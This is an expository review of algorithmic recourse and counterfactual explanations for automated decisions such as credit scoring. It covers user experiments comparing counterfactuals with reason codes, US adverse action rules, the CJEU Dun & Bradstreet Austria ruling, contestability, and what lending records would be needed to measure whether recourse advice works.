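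Comparisons between pairs of changes can provide a better measure of difficulty. People might see a $10,000 raise and $2,000 more in savings, for example, and say which is harder. The Bradley–Terry model gives each change i a positive difficulty score s_i and assumes:

chance that people judge i harder than j = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

If three out of four people consider the raise harder, its score is three times that of the savings. With 20 possible changes there are 190 pairs to compare, so collecting enough answers takes a lot of work. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) found that methods based on this model performed best, but only with extra labels generated by language models, in place of people, to estimate what people find hard.

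A program can also ask each user about their preferences. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) describes a program that learns a person's preferences from their feedback. In *GAM Coach* (2023), a tool by Wang and colleagues, users set a permitted range for each feature and say how hard it would be to change. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), by Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, reports that participants in Wang and colleagues' user studies found the tool useful and preferred personalised plans to the default ones. These findings are participants' opinions of the plans and don't show what happens when people follow them. Budde and colleagues' simulations suggest that personal limits can leave many people without a valid plan.

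### A counterfactual or a list of reasons

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos ran three experiments to test whether counterfactuals are the best form of advice. Participants acted as career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship. Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills. Participants could choose up to four courses over three semesters, each worth one star, and a logistic regression was then used to accept or reject the new application. Participants earned a bonus for each successful plan, and a larger one if the student could reapply sooner.

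In the first experiment, half the tasks came with the nearest counterfactual and the other half with reason codes, a ranked list of the three skills most important in the model. The researchers compare their search for counterfactuals to Growing Spheres, but theirs checked every possible profile, so it was certain to find the nearest one.

The model had no information about the course timetable. In half the tasks, the student could complete the courses in the counterfactual in two semesters. In the rest, those courses took three semesters, although another successful combination took only two. The table shows the results for the 100 participants who passed the attention checks.

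| | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Successful applications | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Semesters needed, timetable fits the advice | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Semesters needed, timetable conflicts with it | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Participants who preferred this format | 74% | 26% |

When the timetable conflicted with the advice, roughly 90% of successful plans based on counterfactuals took three semesters, compared with about 47% of those based on reason codes. Most participants followed the counterfactual closely even when doing so was slow. Reason codes gave participants a rough idea of how the model worked, so they could swap a course offered only later for one that taught another important skill.

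More than a fifth of the plans based on a counterfactual failed, although copying the counterfactual exactly would have succeeded every time. Some participants said they had left out slow courses and tried to make up for them with others. The counterfactual showed them one profile that would work, but not how much each skill counted.

The second experiment added the relative importance of each skill to the list of reasons, with no significant improvement. In the third, participants saw two counterfactuals at once. They succeeded more often than with reason codes, but their successful plans still took longer when the timetable conflicted with the advice. This gives some support to DiCE's approach of offering several options, but two were not enough to cover a circumstance missing from the model.

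In all three experiments, reason codes were the less popular format. People's preferences, which several other studies relied on, may therefore be a poor guide to which explanation helps them most.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Versions of reason codes are already in wide use among lenders. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons, which they do by sending an adverse action notice. Fang and colleagues observe that this practice presupposes applicants can work out what they would need to change.

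In the loan example, a notice might give "balance too low" and "income too low" as reasons. The applicant would not learn that $5,000 more in the bank would be enough, or that a dollar of balance counts five times as much as a dollar of salary. Participants in the study by Upadhyay and colleagues had an easier task because every skill used the same scale and every course added one star. Their success with reason codes may not carry over to a notice about savings, debts and late payments.

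The disclosure rules also don't address whether some groups have to change more than others to get approved. Fang and colleagues suggest that such a gap could be open to challenge under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation allows challenges to a practice that disproportionately burdens a protected group, unless business necessity justifies it.

### The Court of Justice on how different data would have changed a result

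The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what this means for credit scoring.

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the score the company sent her indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

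Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain more. The company argued in court that this would reveal a trade secret. It lost, but still gave CK nothing further. The Vienna court, which had to decide how to enforce the order, appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

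The Court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in a form that CK can understand. She must be able to tell which of her personal data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard.

Paragraph 62 comes closest to counterfactual explanations. For profiling of this kind, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues' statement about a £45,000 income would be such an explanation. The paragraph permits these explanations but does not require them, and leaves the decision in CK's case to the Vienna court.

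The judgment also doesn't require the nearest counterfactual, several counterfactuals, or changes that the person can make. A statement that CK would have passed if she had been ten years older might therefore qualify, though it would be useless as recourse. A single counterfactual could also fall short of the Court's other requirements. If it mentions only the balance, for example, the applicant doesn't learn that the bank also used their salary.

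Trade secrets do not automatically block an explanation. A company that considers information protected must give it to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. The Court held that Austria could not exclude access as a general rule whenever it would compromise a business secret. On 11 March 2025, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the judgment.

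### Contesting a past decision

According to the Court, the main purpose of this right to information is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. Huang and Grote argue that counterfactuals serve this purpose less well than they serve recourse. They define contestability as giving people information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove the decision wrong.

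Recourse takes the decision as given, and the lender and the applicant both want advice that works. An applicant who contests a decision suspects a mistake, which the lender may prefer to keep hidden. The same counterfactual will rarely help with both recourse and contesting a decision, because evidence of discrimination usually concerns features that applicants can't change to get a different result.

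The nearest counterfactual has no special importance for someone contesting a decision. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer's model rejects Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he were white. They argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even though it isn't the smallest change.

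Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. A model might still reject a woman who isn't white if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her if both were. Testing one feature at a time would miss this. With n protected features that each have two values, a full check needs 2ⁿ − 1 counterfactuals, which is 7 for three features and 31 for five.

A decision maker that chooses which counterfactuals to show can leave out the damaging ones. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, warn that explanations designed to be feasible and actionable can lead to such abuse. For example, a bank could give an applicant true and useful advice to save $5,000 more without mentioning that a different race would also have changed the decision, and the applicant would see no reason to complain.

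Another example concerns an error other than discrimination. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he would not be if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. Only someone who knows this can spot the model's mistake from the counterfactual.

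In the other example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual that mentioned this ratio would expose the error, but one about her savings would not. Huang and Grote consider it easier to show Aisha her records and let her correct them. European law already provides for this, since the Court of Justice notes that people have a separate right under the GDPR to check their data. This weakens Wachter and colleagues' argument that counterfactuals are useful for finding such errors, at least where people can see their records.

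Huang and Grote propose letting people ask a limited number of what-if questions, with a case worker who knows the field and has seen similar cases helping them choose what to ask. Kenji could then ask about race directly, whatever the employer preferred to tell him. The limit is necessary because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private data, but people may run out of questions before they find the relevant one. The proposal is untested, and Huang and Grote accept that case workers would make it expensive.

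### What lending records would have to contain

The participants in the experiments on aliens, loan scenarios and internships were all playing a part. Lenders' records could show whether counterfactuals help real applicants, but only if they covered what happened after the refusal as well as the advice itself. For each refused applicant, they would need to contain:

- the applicant's data and the exact explanation they received
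- whether they applied again and, if so, their new data and the date
- which version of the model made each decision
- whether they repaid the loan if they got it.

With the new data, a researcher could tell whether an applicant who was refused again had followed the advice or never managed to. The researcher could use the model version to tell whether an update caused the second refusal, and repayment data to distinguish people who became more creditworthy from those who only raised their score.

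Records of people who never reapplied matter as much as records of those who did. Suppose 1,000 applicants receive a counterfactual, 100 of them reapply and 60 of those get the loan. The success rate is 60% among those who reapplied but 6% among all who received a counterfactual.

Some of the 6% would have succeeded without a counterfactual, because some people's finances improve anyway. To measure the effect, the lender could choose at random who receives a counterfactual and who receives only the principal reasons. If 50 out of 1,000 people in the second group eventually got a loan, the counterfactuals would account for about 10 of the 60 successes in the first group.
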